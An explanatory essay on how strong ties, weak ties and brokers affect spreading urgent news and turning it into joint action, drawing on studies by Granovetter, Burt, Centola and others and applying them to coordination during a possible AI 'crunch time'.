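# Strong ties, weak ties and brokers in crisis coordination

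## What are strong ties, weak ties and brokers?

A social network is a set of people and the relationships between them, which sociologists call ties. Close friendships are strong ties, while acquaintances who meet twice a year at a conference have weak ties. A few people, called brokers, know members of groups that are otherwise unconnected. Which of these relationships is most useful depends on what people want from it, and in a crisis they want two different things.

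A crisis combines a threat to something people care about, surprise, and too little time to decide in the usual way. Because of the surprise, nobody has set up the right contacts beforehand, and because time is short, nobody can set them up now. People mostly have to rely on the network they already have. If someone learns something alarming late on a Friday night, for example, the questions are whom she can reach before Monday and which of those people will act on her word.

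Her first problem is to spread the news, which each person needs to hear only once. Getting people to act together is harder, because they have to believe the report, think that acting is worth some trouble or embarrassment, and expect enough others to act as well. *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973), by the American sociologist Mark Granovetter, made a similar distinction about neighbourhoods that try to organise. Leaflets and radio announcements can make everybody aware of a new organisation, but studies of mass communication had found that people rarely act on such information unless they also hear it from someone they know.

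### Why bridges are usually weak ties

Granovetter defined the strength of a tie as a combination, probably linear, of the time two people spend on it, its emotional intensity, its intimacy (mutual confiding) and the services they do each other. He left the weights and the measurement to later studies. For his purposes, it was enough that people could roughly agree whether a tie was strong, weak or absent. A close friend is a strong tie and an acquaintance is a weak one. He classed the tie to a neighbour one nods to in the street as "absent", but added in a footnote that in a disaster it might be useful to distinguish even such a negligible tie from no tie at all.

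His argument starts with three people. If Eva is a close friend of both Ada and Ben, then Ada and Ben have probably met. One reason is that they both spend time with Eva. If she spends 60% of her time with Ada and 40% with Ben, and the two arrangements are independent, all three will be together 24% of the time. Another reason is that close friends tend to resemble each other, so Ada and Ben, who both resemble Eva, will probably get on. Finally, according to the theory of cognitive balance, people find it a strain to be at odds with a good friend's good friend. These reasons are all weaker when Eva knows the two only slightly.

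The rarest pattern should therefore be the one in which Eva is close to both and they have no tie to each other. Granovetter called this the forbidden triad. To simplify his derivation, he assumed that it never occurs, and he acknowledged that this was an exaggeration. There was some evidence that the pattern is at least uncommon. James Davis had analysed 651 charts of who chose whom, and in 90% of them such triads appeared less often than expected by chance.

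In graph theory, a bridge is a tie that provides the only path between two people. Suppose Eva has strong ties to both Ada and Ben. Ada and Ben then know each other, so Ada can also reach Eva through Ben, and the tie between Eva and Ada is not a bridge. A strong tie can be a bridge only if neither person has another strong tie, which rarely happens outside very small groups, so bridges are nearly always weak ties. Many weak ties, however, are not bridges.

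In a large network, a tie is almost never the only path between two people. Granovetter therefore extended the argument to local bridges, which are ties whose loss would leave the two people at least three steps apart. A tie matters more when the detour around it is longer. One of his diagrams shows a detour of thirteen steps, which would be practically useless in a crisis. In ordinary use, a bridge is a tie that joins two groups with few or no other links between them.

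### Two circles of five

In an example network of ten people, Ada, Ben, Cleo, Dan and Eva are all close to one another, and so are Finn, Gita, Hugo, Iris and Jon. Eva and Finn once spoke on the same conference panel and occasionally exchange messages. Nobody else knows anyone in the other circle, so the network has 20 strong ties and one weak tie, which is a bridge between the two circles.

If Ada and Ben fall out, they can still get word to each other through Cleo, Dan or Eva, and everyone else stays connected too. But if Eva and Finn lose contact, 25 of the 45 pairs of people in the network no longer have any path between them. Granovetter claimed that, on average, removing a weak tie from a real network reduces the chances of transmission more than removing a strong one. His claim rests on an assumption borrowed from Davis, that things flow more readily between two people the more paths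 connect them and the shorter those paths are. Granovetter called this assumption plausible but barely tested.

Now suppose Ada has the alarming news and rings her four friends. If each of them then rings everyone he or she knows except Ada, they make 13 calls, and 12 of these go to people who have already heard. Only Eva's call to Finn spreads the news further, and Finn's four calls reach everyone else. Granovetter likewise argued that if people become a little less eager to repeat a rumour with each retelling, a rumour that travels along strong ties will probably die out within a few cliques. He conceded that without this fading the rumour would eventually reach everyone anyway, and weak ties would only get it there sooner, but in a crisis the delay matters.

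The 12 calls that seemed wasted are more useful if the friends have to do something together. By the end of the evening, Ben has heard the news from Ada, and Cleo, Dan and Eva have each told him that they know it too. Finn has had one call, from a woman he met on a panel, and he can't check the news with anybody because none of his friends knows anyone in Eva's circle. He may well pass it on, but he might not cancel his weekend or risk his job over it.

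### How far the evidence goes

In 1973 the evidence for this was fairly thin. Granovetter cited a study in which Rapoport and Horvath asked the 851 pupils of a Michigan junior high school to rank their eight best friends, then traced chains of friendship from small random samples. Chains of first and second choices reached the fewest pupils, and chains of seventh and eighth choices reached the most. He had also interviewed professionals and managers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of the 54 who had found the job through a contact, 16.7% had been seeing that person at least twice a week, 55.6% less often than that but more than once a year, and 27.8% once a year or less. This is suggestive, but most people have far more acquaintances than close friends, so acquaintances might supply many of the jobs even if weak ties had no special advantage. Granovetter reported this objection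 himself but had no baseline data to settle it.

Ten years later, in *The Strength of Weak Ties: A Network Theory Revisited*, Granovetter (1983) reviewed the studies that had followed and narrowed his claim to say that only weak ties that act as bridges have special value. If Ada meets fifty acquaintances through Ben, she gains little, because Ben could have passed the news to them anyway. The narrower claim helped Granovetter make sense of some awkward results, such as the finding that less educated people in Philadelphia who had found work through acquaintances earned less than others. He suggested that those acquaintances were mostly friends of their friends and relatives, and so offered nothing new.

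The most thorough test in his review was Friedkin's, on 97 biologists in seven departments of one American university. Friedkin counted a tie as strong if both scientists reported talking with the other about current work, and as weak if only one did. He found eleven local bridges, all of them weak, as the theory predicts. Since 69% of all the ties were weak, the probability of that result would have been 0.017 if strength had nothing to do with bridging. However, eleven ties in one university is a small sample, and a one-sided report may sometimes mean only that the other person forgot the conversation.

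Friedkin also raised the possibility that bridges exist but carry little information, which would matter in a crisis. If a regular flow of information needs several short paths between people, a lone bridge is a possible but unlikely route for news. Eva and Finn might go a year without a message, and nobody would know whether their tie still worked until they needed it in a crisis.

Granovetter warned readers not to drop their close friends for a large set of acquaintances. He wrote that people connected by strong ties are more motivated to help each other and are usually easier to reach. He cited Weimann's study of a kibbutz with 280 members, where weak ties carried information between groups while strong ties carried most of the influence on people. Weimann called this a division of labour. Granovetter judged the results for the theory as a whole very encouraging but not conclusive. He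 admitted that he had found many of the studies through personal contact with their authors or because they cited him, so they were not an unbiased sample.

Later tests were much larger but also studied jobs. Stanford Report's *50 years on, Mark Granovetter’s ‘The Strength of Weak Ties’ is stronger* describes experiments on the professional network LinkedIn that covered 20 million people over five years. Weak ties helped careers most in more digital industries, while strong ties did more for job mobility in less digital ones. Looking for a job is slow and seldom requires anyone else to take a risk, so these results provide little evidence about coordination in a crisis.

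### Structural holes and closure

The sociologist Ronald Burt (1992), in *Structural Holes*, shifted attention from the tie to the gap that it crosses. A structural hole is the gap between two people or groups who have no contact with each other, and a broker is someone through whom they can reach each other. The groups may know about each other but be busy with their own affairs. Burt, in *Structural Holes versus Network Closure as Social Capital*, compares the hole to an insulator in an electric circuit. Because people within a group tend to know and think much the same things, seven contacts in three groups provide more new information than seven contacts in one. Burt illustrates this with two people, Robert and James, who each have six strong ties and one weak tie. James's contacts all belong to his own group, while Robert's come from three. Burt compares them by betweenness, a measure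 Freeman proposed in 1977, which is the share of the shortest paths between other people that run through a given person. Robert scores 47% and James about 5%. (In the two circles of five, 20 of the 36 pairs that do not include Eva have their shortest path through her, so she scores 56%. Finn has the same score, and the other eight have zero.) Robert hears things early and from several sides, and he decides what to pass on and how accurately.

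In *Social Capital in the Creation of Human Capital*, James Coleman (1988) considered nearly the opposite kind of network useful. He emphasised closure, the degree to which a person's contacts know one another. All six pairs among Ada's four contacts know each other. Only six of the ten pairs among Eva's five contacts do, because none of her friends knows Finn. Where closure is high, friends compare notes and reputations form, so misbehaviour is hard to hide and the group can punish a member who lets the others down. One of Coleman's examples, which Burt retells, is the rotating-credit association, whose members all pay into a pot and take turns to receive it. Someone who gets the pot early could disappear with the money, so the arrangement survives only where people have good reason to trust each other. Coleman distinguished obligations that people can count on, channels of information,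 and social norms, and he argued that closure supports the obligations and the norms.

For the Friday night problem, the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Structural holes and brokers mainly affect who hears the news, while closure mainly affects who will act on it. Burt similarly concluded that brokerage is the source of new value and that closure can be critical to realising it. There are reasons for caution about both, however. *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (Burt, 2004) reports returns to brokerage in managers' pay, promotions, performance evaluations and well-received ideas. These are gains for the broker, and the group may or may not benefit too. In other work, Burt found that closure is associated with distrust and character assassination as strongly as with trust, so a dense circle can turn on a member as well as support her.

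In Burt's illustration, Robert's ties into the two other groups are strong, and one of them is a bridge in the strict sense, which Granovetter's derivation rules out. The diagram is invented, so it can't refute the derivation, but it shows that on Burt's account the advantage comes from the gap between groups, whether the tie across it is strong or weak. So a person can have a trusted friend in another circle, who would presumably be more useful on a Friday night than an acquaintance there. Granovetter's theory implies only that such friendships are rare, and Friedkin thought that strong bridges tend not to stay bridges for long, because close friends end up introducing their friends to each other.

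### Crunch time

Crunch time is the short period just before or during the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Decisions about AI matter most during this period, and people have the least time to make them.

Ajeya Cotra led technical AI safety grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in 2024. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, she said that once AI systems have automated most of the research at a leading AI company, progress that people expected to take ten or more years might take one or two years, or even six months. By default, a superintelligence that nobody could control might arrive about 12 months after that point. These figures are her judgement, as nobody has measured anything like this. She said AI might instead leap ahead within days or weeks, in which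 case there would be no time to respond and people's networks would hardly matter.

If Cotra is roughly right, though, the AI safety community (the loose collection of researchers, funders and policy people who try to prevent disasters from advanced AI) would have to learn what is happening inside a handful of companies and act on it with people in governments and other fields, within months. She advised doing things with long lead times beforehand, such as stockpiling protective equipment and vaccines. Building trust between people who have never worked together also seems to take long enough that it should be done beforehand.

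She also gave 80,000 Hours a rough assessment of existing ties. Through friends at the AI companies, safety people in the San Francisco Bay Area have some idea of what is coming. But a rumour from a party there cannot influence decisions in Washington, London or Brussels the way official, undisputed information can. She thinks nobody can use such a rumour to raise an alarm or argue for very costly measures.

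## Which ties carry urgent news fastest?

Eva's acquaintance with Finn is the only tie between the two circles of five, and it may also be the slowest in the network. Eva talks to Ada every day, but a month can go by before she has a reason to write to Finn. A tie can reach far because of whom it connects and still be slow because the two people rarely use it. If Granovetter is right that bridges are nearly always weak, the ties that reach furthest will usually be the ones people use least. In 1973 he had no way to measure how much this slows news down. Researchers have since used phone companies' records to see who calls whom, and when, for millions of people.

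### Four months of phone calls

In *Structure and tie strengths in mobile communication networks*, Onnela, Saramäki and colleagues analysed 18 weeks of mobile phone calls between customers of one operator, who made up about 20% of a country's population. They counted two people as connected if each had called the other at least once, and measured the strength of the tie by the total time the two spent talking. The resulting network had 4.6 million people and 7.0 million ties. Nine in ten connected pairs talked for less than about 65 minutes over the 18 weeks.

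They also calculated each tie's overlap, the share of the two people's other contacts that both know. Apart from each other, Ada and Ben both know only Cleo, Dan and Eva, so the overlap of their tie is 1. The overlap is 0.75 for Ada and Eva, because Eva also knows Finn, and 0 for Eva and Finn. In the phone data, overlap rose with talking time for about 95% of ties, as Granovetter's theory predicts. The exceptions were the strongest 5%, mostly pairs who talked to each other for three hours or more and hardly phoned anyone else.

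Onnela and colleagues then deleted ties from the network in order of strength. When they started with the weakest, the network held together until about 80% of its ties were gone, then suddenly fell apart. When they started with the strongest, it shrank gradually without a sudden collapse. Deleting the ties with the least overlap first made the network collapse sooner, at about 60%, presumably because overlap identifies bridges more directly than talking time does. Granovetter's claim about removing weak ties therefore holds up in a network of millions. But the network was hardly fragile, since it could lose three quarters of its ties and still hold together, and no real crisis would remove ties in order of strength.

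The removal test measures reach. To study speed, Onnela and colleagues simulated news spreading from one randomly chosen person. At each step, everyone who knew the news could pass it to each contact, with a probability proportional to the time the two had spent talking. A pair with 100 seconds of conversation had a 2.6% chance per step, while pairs with more than about 65 minutes always passed the news on. The news typically spread quickly within one community, stayed there until someone happened to pass it to another, and then spread quickly there. When the researchers gave every tie the average strength instead, the news spread much faster, because the bridges between communities were now as likely to carry it as the other ties.

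In the simulation with real tie strengths, most people first heard the news through a tie of intermediate strength. Strong ties seldom delivered it first because they mostly join people in the same community, who hear things at about the same time. Weak ties seldom did because people rarely used them. "Intermediate" is relative, though. The typical tie that delivered the news had carried about 100 seconds of conversation in 18 weeks, so most people would call the two acquaintances unless they also met in person.

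The simulation did not track real news, and it assumed that talking time determines the chance of passing news on. Weak ties may also matter more than their talking time suggests. *Attention on Weak Ties in Social and Communication Networks* (Weng, Karsai and colleagues, 2015) examined Twitter, phone calls and emails from the energy company Enron. Strong ties carried most of the traffic in all three, but people devoted much of their attention to their very weakest ties as well as their very strongest. Weng and colleagues suggest that people go to the weakest ties for information, but they inferred this from how people divided their activity between contacts, not from the content of the messages.

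Onnela and colleagues recommended spreading news by deliberately pushing it through weak ties, or by actively searching for information. A simulation in *Roles of Ties in Spreading* (Cui, Yang and Zhou, 2012) gives some support to the first suggestion. At each step, everyone who had the news contacted one neighbour, and the choice could be biased towards weak or strong ties. In all six networks tested, news spread fastest with a moderate bias towards weak ties, while a bias towards strong ties left more people informed in the long run. The model comes from the study of diseases that people can catch repeatedly, so the second result fits a message that people forget and have to hear again, and probably matters less for an alarm that nobody is likely to forget.

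### Strong ties between research groups

Networks of scientists can have nearly the opposite shape. In *The strength of strong ties in scientific collaboration networks*, Pan and Saramäki (2011) built one network from 595,276 preprints and another from 463,357 papers in the Physical Review journals, ignoring papers with more than ten authors. Two scientists had a tie if they had written a paper together. A paper with n authors added 1/(n − 1) to the strength of each tie between them, so a two-author paper added 1 and a six-author paper added 0.2.

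In these networks, overlap fell as ties grew stronger, except among the strongest 3–5%. Removing the strongest ties first shrank the main network faster than removing the weakest first. In Pan and Saramäki's simulation, news spread faster with the real tie strengths than with the same strengths shuffled at random among the ties. Their explanation is that weak ties are mostly inside research groups with junior members, while many strong ties join senior scientists in different groups. Scientists also have a professional reason to keep up such ties, because they need to know what other groups are doing.

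Part of the contrast could come from how Pan and Saramäki measured tie strength. Their measure turns any six-author paper into a dense cluster of weak ties, even if the six share an office. The results held when Pan and Saramäki tried formulas that gave more credit for papers with many authors. But when they ignored the number of authors altogether, 67% of the ties had the same strength, so they could no longer run the removal and spreading tests properly. The time spans also differ. The phone network reflects 18 weeks of contact, while a strong tie between co-authors may reflect papers they wrote decades ago, and they might not be quick to ring each other today.

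Even so, these networks show that close relationships between groups are more common in some professions than Granovetter's theory suggests, and that such ties can carry news far and quickly.

### How long does news take to cross a bridge?

Suppose Eva has a 2% chance of passing the news to Finn in any given hour. The average wait is 1/0.02, or 50 hours. If she hears the news at nine on Friday evening, there is a 30% chance that Finn still doesn't know at nine on Monday morning. For an acquaintance, 2% an hour is high. If the two are in touch about once a month, and Eva waits for the next occasion, the average wait is a month.

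Now suppose that ten such ties join the two circles, and that each independently has the same 2% chance of carrying the news in a given hour. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, so the average wait falls to about 5.5 hours. This requires the people at the near end of the ties to have heard the news already, but news spreads well within a dense circle, as Ada's friends showed with their 12 redundant calls. The assumption of independence is more doubtful, because ten ties are no faster than one if everybody in Finn's circle is asleep or on the same flight.

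Eva and Finn could instead agree to phone each other at once if either hears something serious. The news then reaches Finn in under an hour, as long as he answers his phone. This single tie is faster than ten ordinary ones, although Eva and Finn are no closer than before.

A fixed chance per hour is a simplification even in ordinary times, because people call in bursts. If two people call each other ten times in every 100 hours, at even intervals, someone who gets news at a random moment waits five hours on average for the next call. If they make all ten calls within one hour and none for the next 99, the average wait is about 49 hours. *Multiscale Analysis of Spreading in a Large Communication Network* (2011) describes simulations on the call records of seven million customers of a European operator, in which bursts slowed the spread of news more than the placement of weak ties or the division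 into communities did. Calls also come in clusters, when several people ring each other about the same thing. *The dynamical strength of social ties in information spreading* (2010), which used data on 20 million people, found that these group conversations help news spread quickly nearby, while bursts hinder it over longer distances. According to *From seconds to months* (2015), some studies conflict, and bursts may speed up the very first stage of spreading.

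All these simulations take their calling patterns from ordinary weeks, but people may use their ties differently in a crisis. Someone with alarming news might go through her address book and ring people she hasn't spoken to for years. The calling rate on her weakest ties would then rise the most, since she hardly used them before. Models with fixed rates leave out this change, so they probably underestimate how fast an alarm can cross a bridge. Phone records from real emergencies could show how much people change their habits.

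### How much each contact passes on

An alarm takes ten seconds to deliver, but a crisis keeps producing news afterwards, so it matters how much a contact passes on as well as how soon. Network researchers use "bandwidth" to mean the amount of information a tie carries per unit of time.

Aral and Van Alstyne (2011) argue in *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off* that people with more diverse networks have lower bandwidth, because their contacts in other groups communicate with them less. Suppose a close colleague sends Eva 30 pieces of information a week, six of them new to her, while Finn, a contact in another group, sends two, both new. Finn's messages are far more likely to be worth reading, but the colleague still gives her three times as much new information.

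Whether the colleague or Finn is more useful over time depends on how quickly their knowledge changes. If little is happening, the colleague will soon have told Eva everything he knows, and Finn will be the better source. If the situation changes every day, the colleague always has something new and is in touch with her often enough to pass it on before it goes out of date. Aral and Van Alstyne give three conditions for bridging a structural hole to be worth the lost volume: information must overlap little enough, contacts' knowledge of a topic must be shallow enough, and information must refresh slowly enough. In a fast-moving crisis, the last condition is likely to fail, and the second often fails too, when people need technical detail rather than a headline.

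The evidence comes from the social network and email content of one executive recruiting firm doing ordinary office work, and information can be new without being true or urgent. But the argument suggests a weakness in relying on acquaintances after the first hours of a crisis. Eva's one message to Finn may be enough to alert his circle, but it won't keep them up to date. For that, Eva and Finn would have to start talking every day, which would make their tie stronger.

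### The red balloon contest

On 5 December 2009, the US military research agency DARPA put up ten red weather balloons at public sites across the continental United States and offered $40,000 to the first team to locate them all. The DARPA Network Challenge was meant to test how quickly people could mobilise through the internet and social networks. A senior intelligence analyst had called the task impossible by conventional methods. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had heard about the contest only a few days earlier, found all ten in 8 hours and 52 minutes.

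*Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010) describes how the team recruited people by allotting $4,000 to each balloon. The finder would get $2,000, whoever had recruited the finder would get $1,000, whoever had recruited that person would get $500, and so on. Since each payment is half the previous one, the total stays below $4,000 however long the chain is. The team promised the remainder to charity.

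The MIT scheme let people earn money by telling others, whereas offering $4,000 only to the finder would have made every new recruit a competitor and given people a reason to keep quiet. Under the scheme, even people abroad, who had no chance of seeing a balloon, could profit from knowing someone in the United States. According to *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge*, a retrospective comparing three of the teams, about a third of the tweets spreading word of the MIT team came from outside the country.

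The team recruited almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours before the balloons went up. A team from the Georgia Tech Research Institute, which promised to give its winnings to charity, attracted about 1,400 in three weeks and found nine balloons. The payments seem to have helped, but the teams differed in other ways too, and the causes are hard to determine, according to the retrospective.

The scheme may have succeeded partly because it got people to use their weak ties. *Recruiting Hay to Find Needles* (2019), a study of similar rewards in a contest for ideas, reasons that such rewards encourage people to tell weaker ties as well, because somebody who can't help may know somebody who can. In the example of the two circles, the money would give Eva a reason to message Finn tonight. Consistent with this, Pickard and colleagues found that the gaps between a recruiter's sign-up and those of her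 recruits lacked the very long delays typical of human communication. They did not know whether the payments were responsible, and they report who recruited whom but not how well the two knew each other.

### The limits of fast mobilisation

Each member of the MIT team recruited only 0.8 others on average, too few for recruitment to snowball. At that rate, a chain that starts with one person will end with five on average (1/(1 − 0.8)), and the team's 845 separate chains did average about that many members. The largest had 602. So the team reached thousands of people because it had hundreds of starting points and a few exceptional recruiters. The pattern was similar in a later contest to find "knights" in England, where only 152 of the 1,089 participants recruited anybody (*Homophily and the Speed of Social Mobilization*, 2014).

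If most chains are short, who starts them matters a great deal. Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2020), in *Impossible by Conventional Means*, simulated a campaign to mobilise people in all 50 US states, using data on Facebook friendships between counties. Campaigns did better when they started in a state whose friendships were spread evenly over the other states (correlation 0.54). They did worse when people were less willing to join if a political opponent invited them. Under that condition, a campaign by Democrats in Massachusetts had the most trouble reaching small Republican states such as Wyoming. A tie between two groups is therefore of little use if one side won't take the other's invitation seriously.

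The MIT team may also deserve less credit for its network than it usually gets. A later article in *Communications of the ACM* argues that, to a large extent, people came across a balloon first and joined the team afterwards. They asked the DARPA attendant about the balloon, looked up the contest online and joined the MIT team just before reporting the location. Some of the team's members had noticed this pattern, but there are no published interviews with the finders to show how common it was. Most of the Georgia Tech team's tips also came from strangers who had already seen a balloon and then found the team through Google. Traditional media helped too. After a story in the *New York Times*, visits to DARPA's website rose from about 1,000 a day to an average of 20,000 a day in the last week.

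Finding people who are hard to spot is a tougher test. In the US State Department's Tag Challenge, teams had 12 hours to find five people in five cities in the United States and Europe, with only a mugshot of each. *Targeted Social Mobilisation in a Global Manhunt* (2013) describes how the winning team, which included a veteran of the MIT balloon team and used the same kind of payments, found three of the five. Encouragingly, participants kept directing their messages to suitable people even as time ran out, instead of broadcasting to everyone they knew. Still, Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues (2013), in *Limits of social mobilization*, warn that selection bias may have inflated expectations of such efforts, since few people hear about the appeals that failed.

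False reports are perhaps the most serious problem in using such a network in a crisis. The MIT team received more than 200 reports of balloons, of which 30 to 40 were accurate, according to the retrospective. Shortly after the contest, however, a team member told MIT News that about half of the reports contained inaccurate data, so the exact proportion is unclear. Rival teams had sent some of the false reports on purpose. To filter them out, the MIT team compared the claimed locations with the senders' internet addresses and checked photographs for the attendant and the DARPA banner, which DARPA had not announced in advance. It was also suspicious when several reports described a location in identical words, because real witnesses tend to describe the same place differently. These checks worked because a balloon is a physical object that anyone can go and look at. A rumour about events inside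 a company is much harder to check from outside.

Some teams turned to people they knew to check reports. A team of information schools, which found six balloons, asked colleagues, friends and family who lived near a reported balloon to go and see whether it was there. The Georgia Tech team could not ask its 1,400 members to do this, because rivals were reading its Facebook discussions and any question about a location would have revealed it. Only seven employees saw all the tips. One of the team's leaders later suggested in Communications of the ACM that it would be better for a trusted, invitation-only group to see every report and help check it, while a larger public network sends in the tips.

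## Which ties turn a warning into joint action?

By Saturday morning Eva has phoned Finn, Finn has told the rest of his circle, and all ten people know the alarming news. Suppose the useful response is to sign an open letter, as employees of AI companies did in 2026. Someone who signed alone would achieve little and might lose their job, but ten signatures might be worth the risk. The sociologist Damon Centola (2013) points out that the success of strikes, protests and revolutions usually depends on how many people take part, because even a participant with a lot of time and money can't do the work for everyone.

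Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, give four reasons why people wait for others before doing something costly, risky or controversial. Acting may pay off only if enough others act too. A surprising report is also easier to believe from several people than from one, especially a distant acquaintance, who might have made it up. If several friends have already acted, joining them seems legitimate rather than foolish or disloyal. Finally, people in a gathering stir up each other's anger or enthusiasm. Eva's single call gives Finn hardly any of these reasons to act.

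Centola and Macy call the spread of something a simple contagion if contact with one person is enough to pass it on, as with a cold or a football result. In a complex contagion, a person adopts a behaviour only after several of her contacts have adopted it, and the number she needs is her threshold. If Eva rings Finn three times, she still counts as only one contact towards his threshold.

A threshold protects people from acting on one person's mistake, but only if their contacts have separate grounds for what they do. If Ben hears the news from four friends and it all came from Ada, he may feel four times as sure although he has only one report. A dense circle could therefore act on a false alarm as readily as on a true one. Models of complex contagion generally don't capture this problem, because they include how many contacts have acted but not why.

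### Two circles with a threshold of two

Suppose each of the ten people will sign the letter once two of their contacts have signed. Ada and Ben decide to go first. Cleo, Dan and Eva each know both of them, so they sign as well. Finn knows only one signatory, Eva, and his friends know none, so nobody in his circle signs, even though the bridge between the circles has informed all five of them.

If Dan also knew Finn, Finn would know two signatories and would sign. But Gita, Hugo, Iris and Jon would each know only one signatory, Finn, and the letter would stop at six names. If Dan knew Gita as well, she would know two signatories and would sign. Hugo, Iris and Jon would then each know both Finn and Gita, so they would sign too. Three ties, two to Finn and one to Gita, are enough to get everyone in the circle to sign.

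Several overlapping ties between the same two groups form a wide bridge. How the ties overlap matters as much as how many there are. If three ties end at three different members of Finn's circle, each knows only one signatory, so nobody signs. If all three end at Finn, only he signs. Of the 2,300 ways to choose three of the 25 possible ties between the circles, 1,000 work, so three random introductions would succeed 43% of the time.

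The ties between two circles can let a letter cross in only one direction. When Dan knows both Finn and Gita, a letter that starts in the second circle can also reach the first, because Dan knows two signatories and, once Dan signs, Eva knows two as well, Finn and Dan. If Cleo, rather than Dan, knew Gita, the letter could cross from the first circle to the second but not back.

Centola and Macy worked out the general rule for people arranged in a ring, and it also holds for dense circles. With a threshold of *a*, a bridge needs at least *a* + (*a* − 1) + … + 1 ties, or *a*(*a* + 1)/2. The first person needs *a* contacts on the other side, and each person after that needs one fewer because one more neighbor has already acted. Raising the threshold from three to four therefore raises the minimum from six ties to ten. Bridges need many more ties when people are cautious or the step is dangerous,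 because thresholds are then higher.

The ties that turn a warning into joint action are often close friendships, but they do not have to be. According to *Complex contagions* (2022), strong ties create wide bridges because they cluster together, and such bridges can also span long distances, for example on Facebook.

### Shortcuts that stop a behaviour from spreading

Centola and Macy simulated 40,000 people on a grid, each tied to the eight nearest others. They replaced a growing share of these local ties with ties to random people elsewhere. With a threshold of one, even a few random ties made the behaviour spread faster, as Granovetter's theory would suggest. With a threshold of two, a few random ties made no difference and a moderate number helped, but the behaviour stopped spreading once random ties passed about 10% of the total. With a threshold of three, the limit was about 3%. In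 every run, the behaviour reached either at least 99% of the people or fewer than 1%.

The reason is that overlapping local ties had formed wide bridges all over the grid. Replacing a local tie narrows a bridge that the behaviour needs in order to spread, and the new shortcut is usually too narrow for it to spread across. Because the damage comes from the replacement, a person who keeps her old friends and makes a new acquaintance elsewhere loses nothing in this model, provided that contacts who haven't acted do not discourage her. If they do, each new contact who stays passive makes her more reluctant to act. In practice, people have limited time for relationships, so a new tie often replaces part of an old one.

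Centola and Macy got similar results when thresholds varied between people, and when a few people had far more ties than the rest. Giving some people the status to persuade everyone around them didn't help either, partly because Centola and Macy reduced everybody else's influence to compensate. In another test, an acquaintance had half as much influence as a close friend. Behaviour that a single close friend could pass on then spread about as poorly as behaviour with a threshold of two had spread before.

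The evidence from real groups was indirect. A study of the blogging site LiveJournal found that people were more likely to join a community if their friends in it were also friends with one another. Social movements have often spread from neighbourhood to neighbourhood, or through student dormitories, where many ties overlap. But neighbours also meet face to face and tend to have similar interests, which could also explain this pattern, and Centola and Macy knew of no study that had tested the need for wide bridges directly. They also expected that, as an exception, random ties may help even a complex contagion where many small, dense clusters have few ties between them. Many professional communities probably look more like these clusters than like a grid.

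### Centola's health forum

Three years later, in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) randomly assigned real people to networks. He recruited 1,528 participants from health websites and gave each six or eight anonymous "health buddies". In one kind of network, a participant's buddies were also each other's buddies, while in the other he shuffled the ties so that they mostly were not. Everyone in a matched pair of networks had the same number of buddies and could not add or drop any.

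The behaviour was registering for an internet health forum that only participants could find. Centola started the spread in each network with one person, whose buddies received an email encouraging them to register. Whenever someone registered, her buddies received an email too, so a participant with three registered buddies had received three invitations. He ran six pairs of networks for three weeks, with 98 to 144 people in each network.

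On average, 53.77% of people registered in the clustered networks and 38.26% in the shuffled ones. Registration also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were significantly more likely to register after a second invitation than after one, and a third invitation still helped somewhat. Further invitations had no significant effect, but few participants received that many.

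The number of invitations also affected whether people came back to the forum after registering. Fewer than 15% of those who registered after one invitation ever did, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three. Someone who signs a letter after one request might similarly be the first to back out when her manager objects, although the experiment didn't test that kind of pressure.

The buddies were anonymous and could not talk to one another, so friendship and trust cannot explain the difference between the networks. Overlapping ties were enough to produce it. This suggests that a wide bridge could consist of acquaintances, as long as they know each other. However, registering for a forum is free and takes a minute or two. Centola expected people to need even more reassurance for a difficult step, which is plausible, but his experiment did not test it.

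### When some people act on a single prompt

The first people to register in each of Centola's networks had received only one invitation, because only one person had sent any. With a strict threshold of two invitations, nobody would have joined. Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, argue that people often act below the threshold in this way, and that this reverses the advice about which ties to build. In the field studies they cite, many people adopt a behaviour after one contact has done so, and a second contact raises the adoption rate less than fivefold.

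Eckles and colleagues keep the threshold of two active contacts but add a small chance, q, that a person with only one acts anyway in a given round. They start with n people in a ring, each tied to the two nearest people on either side. If two neighbours begin and nobody acts with only one active contact, the behaviour takes about n/2 rounds to spread around the ring, or 250 rounds for 500 people. They then leave each person tied to one neighbour on either side and replace the other ties with long ties, which join random people across the ring.

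With a strict threshold of two, the behaviour would now get stuck. With a small q, it spreads slowly along the ring, because someone next to the active stretch occasionally acts on a single prompt. Once the stretch is a little over √n people long, two of its long ties will probably end at the same distant person. That person then has two active contacts, so the behaviour jumps across the ring. The total time is at most roughly 4√n/q rounds, apart from a factor that grows very slowly with n. In a large network this is far less than n/2, provided that q is well above 1/√n. In simulations with 1,000 people, from an earlier version of the paper, long ties spread the behaviour faster once q passed 0.74%.

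Because q is the chance in each round and people get many rounds to change their minds, even a q as low as that threshold adds up. Suppose that only Eva and Finn connect the two circles, Eva's circle has signed, and q is 5%. Finn takes 20 rounds on average to sign. His four friends then each have a 5% chance per round, so the first of them signs after about 5.4 more rounds, and the rest follow in the next. The single bridge therefore still brings in the whole circle, but it takes about 26 rounds, while the wide bridge of three ties needs at most three. The difference is about a day if people reconsider every hour, but more than three weeks if they reconsider once a day, and by then the crisis may be over.

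Eckles and colleagues also simulated spread on real networks, including 40 networks of Facebook friends at American colleges and networks from villages in China, India and Uganda. They set q at 5% and measured how long a behaviour took to reach 90% of people. Adding 10% more ties at random sped up the spread more than adding the same number between people who already had a contact in common. In the Chinese villages, 10% more random ties sped it up more than 25% more ties between people with a shared contact. The ranking stayed the same in a variant where q was 0.1%. These networks already contained many overlapping ties, so additional ones may have been less necessary. The result might differ in a community whose members hardly know one another.

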